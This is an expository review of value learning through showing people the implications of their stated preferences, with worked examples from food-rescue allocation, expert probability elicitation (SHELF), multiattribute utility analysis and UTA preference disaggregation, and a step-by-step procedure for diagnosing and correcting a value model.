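# Showing people the implications of their stated preferences as a way to learn their values

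## What does it mean to show people the implications of their preferences?

Value learning means trying to work out what a person cares about, mostly from their choices and statements, so that a machine can act on it. In one approach, a system fits a description of the person's values to some of their answers, works out what that description implies for cases they have not yet judged, shows them those implications, and lets them change whatever looks wrong. People who elicit probabilities from experts do something similar when they read back implied percentiles that the expert never stated.

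Shops and canteens with surplus food call 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Its staff choose an organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. The choice is difficult because donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient is often not the neediest. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping staff, donors, recipients and volunteers build an algorithm to make this choice. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and picked one from each pair. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and a few other factors, and the researchers fitted a weight for each factor to the participant's picks. Most participants then also wrote their own scoring rule.

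One staff member, whom *WeBuildAI* labels F3, wrote a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, although her choices between pairs had favoured short drives. On 50 new pairs, her rule contradicted her own answer seven times, and the model fitted to her choices did so four times. A researcher went through each of these cases with her on paper, and she kept the fitted model. She said the rule appealed to her as a way of pushing herself beyond operational thinking, but that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The gap was wider for R2, the director of a shelter and food pantry. The model fitted to his choices matched 90% of his new answers, and his own rule matched 76%. He kept the rule because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

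The fitted weights are a value model, a description of what a person cares about that predicts their choices. An implied choice is what the model predicts for a case the person has not yet judged. A correction is a change the person makes, after seeing an implication, to an earlier answer, a weight, a feature, or the implied choice itself. The feedback stage is the part of the session in which the person sees implications and can make corrections. F3 and R2 had a rather limited feedback stage, since they could only choose between two finished models at the end.

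### Why a few answers leave many value models open

People seem unable to state their weights when asked, so somebody has to infer them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive a donor kidney, most participants recognised weighing up features as close to what they had been doing. They could say which features counted for more, but not by how much.

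The usual starting point is a linear utility. Describe each option by a list of numbers x, one per feature, and give the person a list of weights w. The utility of the option is then u = w·x: multiply each feature by its weight and add up. People do not choose with perfect consistency, so a second formula turns utilities into probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person picks option A over option B is

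P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

Equal utilities give 50%, and a wider gap pushes the figure towards certainty. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe this as the standard model for training language models on human comparisons. (The food-donation study used a close relative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed noise.)

In a made-up example, a fitted model adds 0.6 points to a food pantry's score for every ten percentage points of local poverty and subtracts 1 point for every ten minutes of driving. A pantry 40 minutes away, in a neighbourhood with 50% poverty, scores 3 − 4 = −1. A pantry 10 minutes away, in a neighbourhood with 10% poverty, scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The gap is 0.6, so the model predicts a probability of about 65% that the person would pick the nearer pantry, even though its neighbourhood is less poor.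 Someone who thinks she puts need first may well object to that prediction.

The model could be wrong about her, or she could be wrong about herself. Suppose she had answered only two questions. In the first, with equal drives, she picked the poorer neighbourhood. In the second, she picked a place with 20% poverty, 10 minutes away, over one with 30% poverty, 40 minutes away. Let r be the weight on ten points of poverty divided by the size of the weight on ten minutes of driving. If we treat her answers as free of noise, the first shows that r is above 0 and the second that it is below 3. The model above has r = 0.6. A model with r = 0.9 also agrees with both answers, but it favours the far, poor pantry, with the same 65% probability. Which pantry a model favours in the new case depends on whether r is above or below 0.75, and her answers do not settle that.

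It is hard to infer people's values from their choices for two reasons. First, real options differ in dozens of ways at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wants small classes and a liberal arts focus, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and nothing in a plain Bradley–Terry model makes that a worse explanation. Second, choices also depend on beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can.

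Demonstrations can also be hard to interpret because people don't always attend to everything they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations don't show whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or was too focused on the cup to attend to it. In their model, each feature has a weight (how much it matters to the teacher) and a level of attention, and behaviour depends only on the product of the two. When attention is near zero, every possible weight fits the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not reveal the right one.

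These cases all resemble ones the person has already judged, but De Font-Reaulx also points to cases that never come up. Most people would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, though few have ever had occasion to show it. De Font-Reaulx thinks such values are predictable because they follow from more basic ones, such as wanting to stay healthy. A linear model over surface features doesn't contain these links between values. It may also be misspecified, meaning that no set of weights would let it express the person's preferences. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) lists misspecification among the main obstacles to modelling moral choices. Something like this happened at 412 Food Rescue, where some fitted models gave steadily more weight to larger organisations. Participants disagreed with this, and the rules people wrote themselves often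 raised the weight in steps.

### Four things to show

The simplest thing to show someone is the choice their preferences imply in a new case, such as a prediction that she would send the food to the nearer pantry. In robotics, the equivalent is a rollout, which is a run of the behaviour that the robot's current reward function (an artificial agent's value model) leads to. The coffee teacher would watch the arm swing and might notice that it passes close to the laptop. Merker and colleagues compare watching rollouts with having the robot state in words which feature it is unsure about.

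Economists have shown people conflicts among their own past answers, which requires no fitted model of the person. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. They then showed the students where their choices violated the axioms, or general rules of consistent choice, of a standard theory of risk and time, and let them reconsider. Transitivity, for example, is the axiom that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Showing people these conflicts involves no prediction that could be wrong, although a person may reasonably reject the axiom.

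In medicine, patients are often shown a score for each available option. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that help patients work out what matters to them in a health decision. In one family of methods, multicriteria decision analysis, the patient states how much each attribute of a treatment matters, and these weights are used to calculate how well each option fits. The weights are not inferred from the patient's choices, and the scores cover only the decision at hand.

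A verbal summary of someone's inferred values shows them the reasons behind a verdict instead of the verdict itself. In a study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants read statements of their inferred values, such as "You aren't into action intensity", after each choice between two films. Some participants could affirm or remove each statement, and others could move it along a five-step scale from skipping to loving.

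These displays catch different errors. A person may agree that she values honesty but object to what the fitted weight on honesty implies for a particular friend. She may also accept an implied choice even though the model arrived at it for the wrong reason. Each field has mostly studied its own preferred display, so a good result for option scores in a clinic is only weak evidence about rollouts or verbal summaries.

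### What would count as an improvement

"Improves" can mean at least four things, and the studies differ in which of them they measure.

Better prediction is the easiest to test. Researchers leave some choices out when fitting the model and count how many of them it predicts correctly, as with the 50 new pairs at 412 Food Rescue. Greater consistency means that a person's answers break fewer axioms, and the Cornell students improved on almost all of the axioms tested. Values congruence is agreement between the option a person chooses and what they said mattered to them. Witteman and colleagues recommend that trials report values congruence, decisional regret and the decision itself as separate outcomes.

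Lasting endorsement is the most demanding of the four. The person accepts the model or the choice on seeing it, and still accepts it later, when the display is gone. Checking again later matters because people's moral choices can change over time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Answers hardly changed on uncontroversial pairs. On controversial ones, people departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time, and models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions.

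In the second of their two experiments, a window after each choice named the patient who was about to get the kidney and let the participant go back. People went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs, where 12 to 14% of their answers departed from their usual one. The window only repeated the choice they had just made, so it tested for slips and didn't show them anything inferred from their choices. Still, the result suggests that a click on "yes" seconds after a choice is weak evidence of what the same person will say next week. A prediction that someone will click "yes" is even weaker evidence, and *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) insists on keeping predicted acceptance separate from the person's actual agreement.

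Better measurement would not make these measures agree. A model that predicts people's choices well also predicts their mistakes. De Font-Reaulx considers someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it does little harm. A system that followed an accurate model of this person's choices would supply the cigarettes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) likewise finds little support for the idea that people take the option someone chooses most often to be the one that person values most. Even a crude rule can produce consistent choices, since always choosing the nearest pantry breaks no axiom. Congruence can rise because the choice moved towards the person's stated values, or because the person restated the values to suit the choice. Prediction and endorsement moved in opposite directions for R2, and his is not an isolated case. In the film study, letting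 people affirm or remove inferences changed held-out accuracy by −0.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but people clearly preferred the resulting summaries.

There is also no agreed way to identify which choices could be improved. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern shows up in a related task where it is plainly an error. In their experiments on risky choices, the methods identified different choices as improvable. A study that reports "better" choices therefore relies on a particular definition of better.

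### Compared with what?

A feedback stage takes time that could be spent asking more questions. In the two-pantry example, if the system shows the woman its implied choice and she says no, it can infer that r is probably above 0.75. Asking her to choose between the same two pantries would have given it the same information. Showing her the implied choice is therefore worth the time only if it does something that a plain question doesn't. For example, it might lead her to correct an earlier answer or name a feature that the model left out.

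A fair test compares the feedback stage with the same amount of time spent on ordinary extra questions. In the experiment with the confirmation window, people spent just under ten seconds on average on each hard kidney pair, so a five-minute feedback stage takes as long as about thirty of them, which is a lot for someone who has answered only twenty questions so far.

To compare how much effort different kinds of questions take, researchers need to time them, not just count them. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that ranking a list took longer per round than comparing a pair, but no longer per item. Richer feedback can also take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who marked up passages in two responses as well as ranking them needed 455 seconds per pair, against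 419 for the ranking alone, presumably because most of the effort went into reading. At that rate, annotators could complete about eleven of the detailed annotations in the time it takes to do twelve plain rankings. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) recorded total time to see whether questions about features demand more effort than plain comparisons.

Few studies of displays test whether they add more than further choices would. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted models to the same 20 choices with and without people's edits, which shows what the edits add but not what spending the same time on more choices would have added. In their learning curves, the advantage of the edits was largest after a handful of choices and shrank as choices accumulated, which gives some reason for caution. In the food-donation study, thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions after writing their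 rules, so a fitted model that matched them well may have done so because of the reflection or just because of the extra data.

Ordinary questions do not seem, by themselves, to show people what a system has learned. In the robot studies of *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), people understood the robot's learning no better after questions chosen purely for their informativeness than after random ones. Answering extra questions can still change a person's views, though. One volunteer at 412 Food Rescue had favoured small organisations in some answers and large ones in others. While writing a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then used a new round of pairs to test whether that view held up. A control group that answers more questions gets some of this practice too, so it should face the same tests as the feedback group on all four yardsticks, including the one that requires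 asking everybody again some weeks later.

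## How do elicitors of expert probabilities use implied percentiles?

Suppose a planner wants to know how many days a bridge repair will take. An engineer can't draw a full probability curve, but she can name a few points on it. A statistician fits a curve to those points, reads back other points on the curve, and lets her change whatever looks wrong. Elicitors routinely include this feedback step. The curve describes the engineer's beliefs rather than her values, so the evidence from this field concerns a problem closely related to value learning.

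### A session, step by step

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of templates, guidance and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes how a session runs. The facilitator and the expert first agree on exactly what the unknown quantity is and review the evidence together. The expert then gives a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that she would be very surprised if the true value lay outside them. To test these bounds, the facilitator asks her to imagine someone reporting that the true value lies just outside them. If she would believe the report rather than suspect a mistake, her range is too narrow.

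Next she gives her median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. Then she gives her quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. The lower quartile is the 25th percentile, so she thinks there is a 25% chance that the truth lies below it.

The facilitator enters these answers into software documented in Oakley's *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework*. For each of several families of curve, including the normal, the gamma and the lognormal, the software searches for the curve whose probabilities at the expert's three values are closest, by least squares, to 25%, 50% and 75%. A separate command lists any other percentile or probability that each fitted curve implies. The facilitator reads some of these back to the expert. If one looks wrong to her, she can revise a judgement or ask for a different family, and the facilitator fits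 the curve again. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (Pitcan, 2026) describes the same loop in three steps: elicit summaries, fit a distribution, and assess whether it is adequate.

### Two curves through the same three answers

Say the engineer gives a median of 20 days and quartiles of 15 and 27. The quartiles of a normal distribution always lie 1.349 standard deviations apart. Hers are 12 days apart, so a normal curve with her median and the same gap has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 12/1.349, or 8.9. The 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, at about 5 and 35 days. (SHELF's least-squares rule gives a slightly different normal curve, with percentiles of about 6 and 35.)

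If a quantity has a lognormal distribution, its logarithm follows a normal curve. The same calculation on the logarithms of 15 and 27 gives a standard deviation of 0.436. The 5th percentile is therefore 20 × e^(−1.645 × 0.436), or about 10 days, and the 95th is about 41 days.

| | Engineer's answer | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Median | 20 | 20 | 20 |
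| 75th percentile | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| 5th percentile | not asked | 5 | 10 |
| 95th percentile | not asked | 35 | 41 |
| Chance of more than 40 days | not asked | 1% | 6% |

The lognormal curve fits her answers better, but not by enough to rule out the normal curve. The normal curve gives a 29% chance that the repair takes less than 15 days, where she said 25%, and Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, notes that facilitators often expect experts to be precise only to within five percentage points. Reading her the 5th percentile implied by each curve may separate the two much faster. If she replies that the steel alone takes a week to arrive, the normal curve can be ruled out. The choice matters to a planner who must pay a penalty if the repair takes more than 40 days, because the lognormal curve makes this more than four times as likely as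 the normal curve does.

Gosling shows that the ambiguity can be much worse than this. If an expert gives a median of zero and quartiles of −0.67 and 0.67, a normal curve and a much heavier-tailed Cauchy curve both fit perfectly. The 95th percentile is 1.6 on the normal curve and 4.3 on the Cauchy. Asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles as well doesn't necessarily help. Once Gosling allowed for small imprecisions in all five answers, almost any symmetric, single-peaked curve could still fit. Gosling therefore recommends a feedback stage, but warns that it cannot make the expert's judgements more precise.

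The percentiles that separate the curves best are also among the hardest for people to judge. O'Hagan asked people on a training course about a taxi journey that would take 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first named a time that they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed, and others a time that they were almost sure it would not exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small class, but the result suggests that people don't distinguish well between "95%" and "almost sure". The engineer might therefore accept 41 days as her 95th percentile when it is really her 99th, as it is on the normal curve. Her reaction to an implied percentile is probably most informative when she can give a reason for it, such as the delivery time for steel.

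Feedback can also show that a family of curves cannot express what people believe, which is equivalent to misspecification in a value model. In 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health on how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. Five experts gave their own judgements privately, discussed them, and then agreed on probabilities that a rational impartial observer might hold after listening to them. The group rejected the first curve fitted to these probabilities, a Student-t, because it is symmetric and their judgements were skewed. They settled on a lognormal curve shifted to start at −2%. O'Hagan pointed out that this ruled out any fall of more than 2%. The experts recognised that this might not be strictly realistic, but accepted the curve as accurate enough. Someone who accepts an implication may therefore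 mean only that it is good enough for the purpose at hand.

### A translator revises his answers

*Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances* (Alhussain and Oakley, 2017) reports a real session in which the feedback changed the result. The expert, a translator, estimated his average time per page for translating a book on creative writing from English into Arabic. He was 90% certain that it lay between 30 and 40 minutes. The normal curve fitted to this answer had 1st and 99th percentiles of 28 and 42 minutes, and he accepted both.

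To learn how much individual page times vary, the facilitator then asked what share of pages would take between 35 and 45 minutes if the average were exactly 35. The translator gave approximate limits of 33% and 40%. The facilitator showed him two bell curves of page times, one for each limit, and he agreed that the fit represented his beliefs.

Next, the facilitator asked him to imagine a book of 100 pages and showed him an interval for the fifth quickest page. The translator thought these times were too long. He changed his answers until he was satisfied with what they implied, and ended with limits of 30% and 35%. With fewer pages close to the average, more of them are very quick or very slow. (Alhussain and Oakley give the interval he rejected as 12 to 23 minutes. Recalculating from his answers gives roughly 15 to 26 minutes before the revision and 12 to 23 after it, so the published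 interval probably belongs to the final fit.)

The translator had already approved this model when he saw it as two curves, and he noticed the problem only when he saw what it meant for a particular page. Because a normal curve is symmetric, making the quickest pages quicker also made the slowest pages slower, by about three minutes on the same recalculation, though he hadn't complained about those. He was content with the final result, but someone correcting a value model could easily change other implications in this way without noticing.

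### Showing predictions instead of parameters

The facilitator could have shown the translator the fitted variance, but few people have an intuition for variance in square minutes. Alhussain and Oakley use exam marks to show how an expert can judge a proportion instead. If marks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60, and an expert is certain that between 25% and 45% of students will score from 60 to 70, her judgement implies a standard deviation between about 6 and 15, without her having to think about the standard deviation itself.

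In predictive elicitation, statisticians ask experts about outcomes that a model predicts and work back to the model's parameters. Hosack (2023), in *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions*, summarises the principles that Kadane and Wolfson set out for it in 1998. Elicitors should ask only about observable quantities, ask for percentiles or probabilities, and give the expert feedback. Alhussain and Oakley follow this advice only in part. They worry that an expert who predicts the time for a single page will settle on one guess about how much pages vary and forget that the guess is uncertain. So they ask about the average and about shares of pages, and use predicted page times only for feedback.

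Predictions are easier for experts to think about, but they often provide less information about the parameters. In their paper on the software package *elicito*, Bockting and Bürkner (2025) point out that many different models can match an expert's answers equally well. They suggest fitting the model several times from different starting points and going through the results with the expert. If some of the fitted models look implausible to her, her answers don't yet determine the model, and the elicitor needs to ask for more information. The same check would help in the two-pantry example, where models with quite different weights fit everything the woman had said.

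### What the guidelines recommend and what supports it

Almost everyone who writes guidance on elicitation recommends giving experts feedback. In *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues reviewed 16 sets of guidelines from fields such as food safety, nuclear regulation and actuarial science. Fifteen discussed the importance of feedback and revision, though three of those didn't explain how to do it, and none of the 16 advised against it. The journal version, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021), also recommends giving experts feedback during the session and a chance to revise afterwards.

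Only one of the guidelines contains a warning about a possible harm. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol and colleagues caution that experts with extreme views may drift towards what most others reported. This risk concerns seeing other people's judgements, so it is a weak argument against showing experts the implications of their own.

There is much less experimental support than the agreement would suggest. Bojke and colleagues found that almost all the choices an elicitor has to make have little empirical evidence behind them. A short search found no experiments that ran the same elicitation with and without reading back fitted percentiles, though it could have missed some.

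Some related results are encouraging. In one experiment that Bojke and colleagues review, epidemiologists and ecologists gave a range for an unknown quantity, then said how likely the truth was to fall inside it, and could revise the range. This step led to wider ranges, which is usually an improvement because people tend to be overconfident. Other research suggests that people are better at evaluating an interval than at producing one. If that also holds for intervals that come from a fitted curve, reading them back should help. But these participants were reconsidering their own ranges, so the experiments don't test whether showing people a model's implications adds any benefit.

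Bojke and colleagues also ran experiments in which participants saw simulated patient data and then stated their beliefs. Because everyone's knowledge came from the simulation, the researchers could measure how far each participant's beliefs were from the distribution the data supported. In one experiment, participants saw a summary of a group's judgements and could revise their own. Those who revised were no more or less accurate than those who didn't. This is weak evidence about feedback, since participants chose whether to revise, and the feedback came from a group rather than from a curve fitted to their own answers. The same set-up would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could show implied percentiles to a random half of the participants, give the other half the same time to reconsider unaided, and compare how close each half came to the distribution the data supported.

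Studies without a control group show at least that experts use the feedback. In *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*, experts described how they thought post-traumatic stress develops in children with burn injuries, while software drew the distributions their answers implied. Recordings show that three of them reconsidered and adjusted their distributions in response. But the display didn't eliminate overconfidence. One expert claimed to be very uncertain, yet ended up with a 99% interval from 27 to 42 for the children's average starting score, which the researchers thought too narrow to match that claim.

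An expert's satisfaction with the final curve is also a weak test, because the session normally continues until she is satisfied. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* describes a stricter one. Experts on a very rare disease answered six questions, and the statisticians fitted distributions to only four of the answers. They compared the other two answers with those the fitted distributions implied, much as a held-out choice tests a value model. The differences were not large. If they had been, the facilitators would have encouraged the experts to reconsider the first four answers.

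### Forecasts have outcomes to be scored against

An expert's probability distribution may misrepresent what she believes, or it may represent her beliefs faithfully when they are badly wrong. Reading back percentiles mainly addresses the first problem. For the second, elicitors can sometimes compare the expert's judgements with the facts. In a protocol developed by Roger Cooke, experts also answer "seed" questions whose answers the facilitator knows, and those who do well get more weight. O'Hagan cites analyses that set some seed questions aside and found that weighting experts this way predicted those answers better than weighting everyone equally. Weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, tend to be well calibrated within their own field.

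So even without a controlled trial, elicitors could in principle find out whether a revision was an improvement. They could time the translator over a few hundred pages and see whether his first or revised answers were more accurate. Preferences usually can't be checked this way. If a woman rejects an implied choice and changes the weight she gives to poverty, her later choices can show whether the model now predicts her better, but no outcome will show how much weight poverty should have had. Studies of preferences have to rely on indirect measures, such as consistency and lasting endorsement.

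## How is a value model fitted, shown and corrected?

When someone rejects a choice implied by her stated preferences, the system has to work out what went wrong from her answers alone, and the right correction depends on the cause.

Take a made-up example. A hiker uses a route planner that gives every route a time and a risk score in points. She would accept 1 extra point of risk to save 10 minutes, but not to save 5. A point of risk therefore costs her between 5 and 10 minutes. The simplest value model has one unknown, c, the number of minutes that a point costs. It implies that she will take the riskier route whenever

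minutes saved > c × extra points.

The planner sets c at the midpoint, 7.5.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Elicit. The person makes choices, ranks options or states trade-offs, and the system stores each answer separately.
2. Fit. The system finds the value models that agree with the answers, or come closest, and picks one to work with.
3. Derive implications. It calculates what that model implies for cases the person has not judged.
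4. Show. It presents some of those implications (choosing which ones is a problem in itself).
5. Record the correction. The system stores what the person changed and, if she gives one, her reason.
6. Diagnose. It checks whether any model of the same form agrees with everything she has now said. If none does, it asks a follow-up question.
7. Refit. Depending on the diagnosis, it changes the stored answers, the weights or the form of the model.
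8. Stop, or go back to step 3. The session can end when the models that still fit all agree about the decisions she faces, or when she has had enough.

The hiker goes through this loop twice. With c at 7.5, five points of risk are equivalent to 37.5 minutes, so the model implies that she would accept them to save 40 minutes. She refuses, which means that c is above 8, and the planner raises it to 9. Five points are now equivalent to 45 minutes, so the model implies that she would accept them to save an hour, but she refuses that too.

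| Offer | Model implied | Her answer | What it requires | Values of c left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for 10 minutes | nothing yet | accept | c below 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 1 point for 5 minutes | nothing yet | refuse | c above 5 | 5 to 10 |
| 5 points for 40 minutes | accept | refuse | c above 8 | 8 to 10 |
| 5 points for 60 minutes | accept | refuse | c above 12 | none |

No value of c fits all four answers. A fitting program will still return a number, which makes it easy to skip the diagnosis.

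### Consistency checks in decision analysis

Decision analysts were using most of these steps by 1975. That year Howard Raiffa and Ralph Keeney circulated *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, a book manuscript on how to build a utility function for someone whose goals conflict. Keeney's *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) describes such checks at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering firm that wanted to quantify its objectives. He worked mainly with one executive, Keshavan Nair.

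Keeney checked some of Nair's answers against what his other answers implied. Nair said that retained earnings of 2% of fees were as good as an even chance of 0% or 8%. If 0% has a utility of 0 and 8% a utility of 1, then 2% has a utility of 0.5. He also said that 4% was as good as an even chance of 2% or 8%, which gives 4% a utility of 0.75. He should therefore have been indifferent between a certain 4% and a 75% chance of 8% with a 25% chance of 0%. When Keeney offered him that choice, he said he was indifferent.

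Other checks tested the form of the model before any weights were fitted. The models Keeney used require preferential independence, which means the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. This condition failed when he and Nair split base pay into three grades of staff. Because the firm cared about equity between the grades, the amount of retained profit it seemed reasonable to give up for raises in the lowest grade depended on what the higher grades were getting. They went back to a single figure for base pay, which was simpler, and left the planning committee to keep equity in mind. They also dropped an attribute that others already covered and merged two about the retirement plan.

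Nair changed one of the firm's targets after seeing what it implied. An earlier committee had set the ideal level of training at 2.25 "degrees" per professional, counting a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three. Keeney and Nair noticed that if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, half would need doctorates. After looking at a table of such distributions, Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1, which in that case would require 35% to have doctorates. He had also said that having retained earnings at their best level and everything else at its worst was as good as a 67% chance of having everything at its best. He kept the 67% after seeing a table of what other percentages would imply for two further gambles.

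The program that calculated this second table comes from *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Sicherman, 1975). Keeney and Sicherman wrote it because they thought existing methods did not show people the implications of their preferences straight away. A user names pairs of outcomes that seem equally good, and the program works out the relative weights. It then lists other outcomes that those weights make equally good. With c at 9, the hiker would see that 1 point is worth 9 minutes, 2 points 18 and 5 points 45. If the listed outcomes don't look equally good to the user, he changes the weights until they do. He can also enter a new pair, and the program calculates how far all the weights would have to be scaled up or down to agree with it.

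This is close to the procedure above, but neither report shows that the feedback improved anyone's model. Keeney and Sicherman illustrated their program with a simulated session about siting Mexico City's airport, and the work at Woodward-Clyde had no comparison group. One participant there said he used to feel he "didn't completely comprehend all the implications of" his "subjective judgments", and that explicit trade-offs helped considerably.

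A 1965 study used implied choices purely as a test. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, reports that Yntema and Klem fitted utility functions to 20 US Air Force pilots' judgements of how safe it was to land with a given cloud ceiling, visibility and amount of fuel. Each pilot then chose between the two situations in each of 40 held-out pairs, and the researchers compared these choices with the ones the pilot's function implied. They found the results satisfactory. Keeney's survey doesn't mention any corrections.

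### Fitting a ranking and handing one back

Keeney's questions are hard to answer because few people have ever had to imagine one goal fully achieved and every other at its worst. Preference disaggregation instead starts from people's judgements about whole options and infers the values behind them. Its best-known method is UTA, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published in 1982. Newer work such as *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) still builds on it.

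The person ranks a few reference options. As *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) points out, these need not be among the options she has to decide between, so she can rank ones she already knows. UTA then looks for an additive value function, in which each attribute has its own curve and an option's value U is the sum of its heights on the curves. The curves consist of straight segments and never fall as an attribute improves. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, set out the search as a linear programme. Each reference option a gets two error terms, σ⁺(a) and σ⁻(a), neither of which can be negative. The programme chooses the curves and errors that minimise the total error

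F = Σ (σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a)),

on condition that whenever she ranked a above b,

U(a) + σ⁺(a) − σ⁻(a) ≥ U(b) + σ⁺(b) − σ⁻(b) + ε,

where ε is a tiny positive number that rules out ties. If the smallest possible F is zero, at least one value function reproduces her ranking exactly. If it is above zero, none does. Greco and colleagues then list three possible moves: give the curves more segments, ask her to revise the ranking, or accept a function whose ranking is close to hers. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) adds that someone should tell her why no function fits, so that she can deal with the conflict, for example by revising some of her judgements.

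When F is zero, many functions usually fit, and UTA uses just one. Greco and colleagues keep them all, and call a preference "necessary" if every function that fits the person's answers agrees on it and "possible" if at least one does. They show her the necessary preferences for all the options, and she can add to these or contradict them. They also suggest collecting her judgements a few at a time, so that she can see how each one affects the result.

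This distinction separates the hiker's two refusals. When the planner offered to save her 40 minutes in exchange for 5 points, c could still be anywhere from 5 to 10. She might accept, but any c above 8 implied that she would refuse. By the time it offered to save her an hour for 5 points, c lay between 8 and 10, so the points were worth at most 50 minutes to her, and every remaining model implied that she would accept. A planner that shows only its best guess hides this difference. It could easily label the first prediction "this is a guess" and the second "this follows from what you told me".

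It also gives the planner a sensible place to stop. If c lies between 8 and 10 and tomorrow's choice is 2 extra points for 30 minutes, the answer is yes under every remaining model, and narrowing the range further won't change the advice.

### Four causes of a rejected implication

If the models that fit her answers disagree about a case, the simplest explanation for a rejection is that the planner had too little data and guessed wrong. It can add her refusal to the stored answers and refit without asking a follow-up question.

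If all of them agree and she still says no, more data of the same kind won't help. She may have made a slip or changed her mind, or the model may be misspecified. To tell these apart, the planner should repeat both questions behind the conflict, 1 point for 10 minutes and 5 points for an hour. It should ask them plainly rather than announce a contradiction, which might push her into a consistency she doesn't want.

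Suppose she now refuses 1 point for 10 minutes. The planner should ask whether she meant her earlier answer at the time. If she misread the question, it was a slip, and only that answer needs to change. If she meant it but has since thought harder about what a fall would involve, she has changed her mind. Her other early answers may then be out of date too, so the planner should ask some of those questions again. The slip could also be in the newer answer. If she now accepts 5 points for an hour, c goes back to between 8 and 10.

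If she gives both answers again, the model is probably misspecified. It is then useful to ask her, "What makes 5 points for an hour different from 1 point for 10 minutes?" How to correct the model depends on her reply. She might say that each extra point is worse than the one before, that she wouldn't take such a route however much time it saved, or that those routes cross a river.

Real answers are noisier than this. Under the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, every answer is possible, so the planner has to judge how unlikely her answers are rather than whether any c fits them. With c at 9, accepting 5 points for an hour leaves her 15 minutes better off. If 5 minutes counts as one unit of utility, the chance that she refuses is 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. One such refusal could easily be a slip. If her errors were independent, two refusals would have a probability of about 0.2%, which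 is a good reason to doubt the model. But her errors may not be independent, since someone who misreads a question once can misread it again the same way.

The planner can also wrongly attribute a correction to too little data. A value of c between 8 and 10 explained the hiker's refusal to accept 5 extra points to save 40 minutes. But if she would refuse 5 extra points however much time she saved, her refusal gives no information about c, and the planner should have kept the range at 5 to 10. The planner should therefore sometimes ask for a reason even when the model can fit the correction.

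### What each kind of correction does to the model

The hiker's refusal of 5 points for 40 minutes was a new data point that ruled out some values of c and changed nothing else. Her refusal of 5 points for an hour needs a bigger change, and several are possible. All the models below predict that refusal, but their predictions about other offers differ.

| Correction | Model afterwards | 1 point for 10 minutes | 3 points for 35 minutes |
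|---|---|---|---|
| She changes her first answer to "no" | c above 12 | refuse | refuse |
| She edits the weight | c = 13 | refuse | refuse |
| She says each point is worse than the last | 7.5 minutes for the first point, 15 for each one after | accept | refuse |
| She adds a feature, river crossings | c from 5 to 10, plus a penalty for crossing | accept | accept, if there is no crossing |
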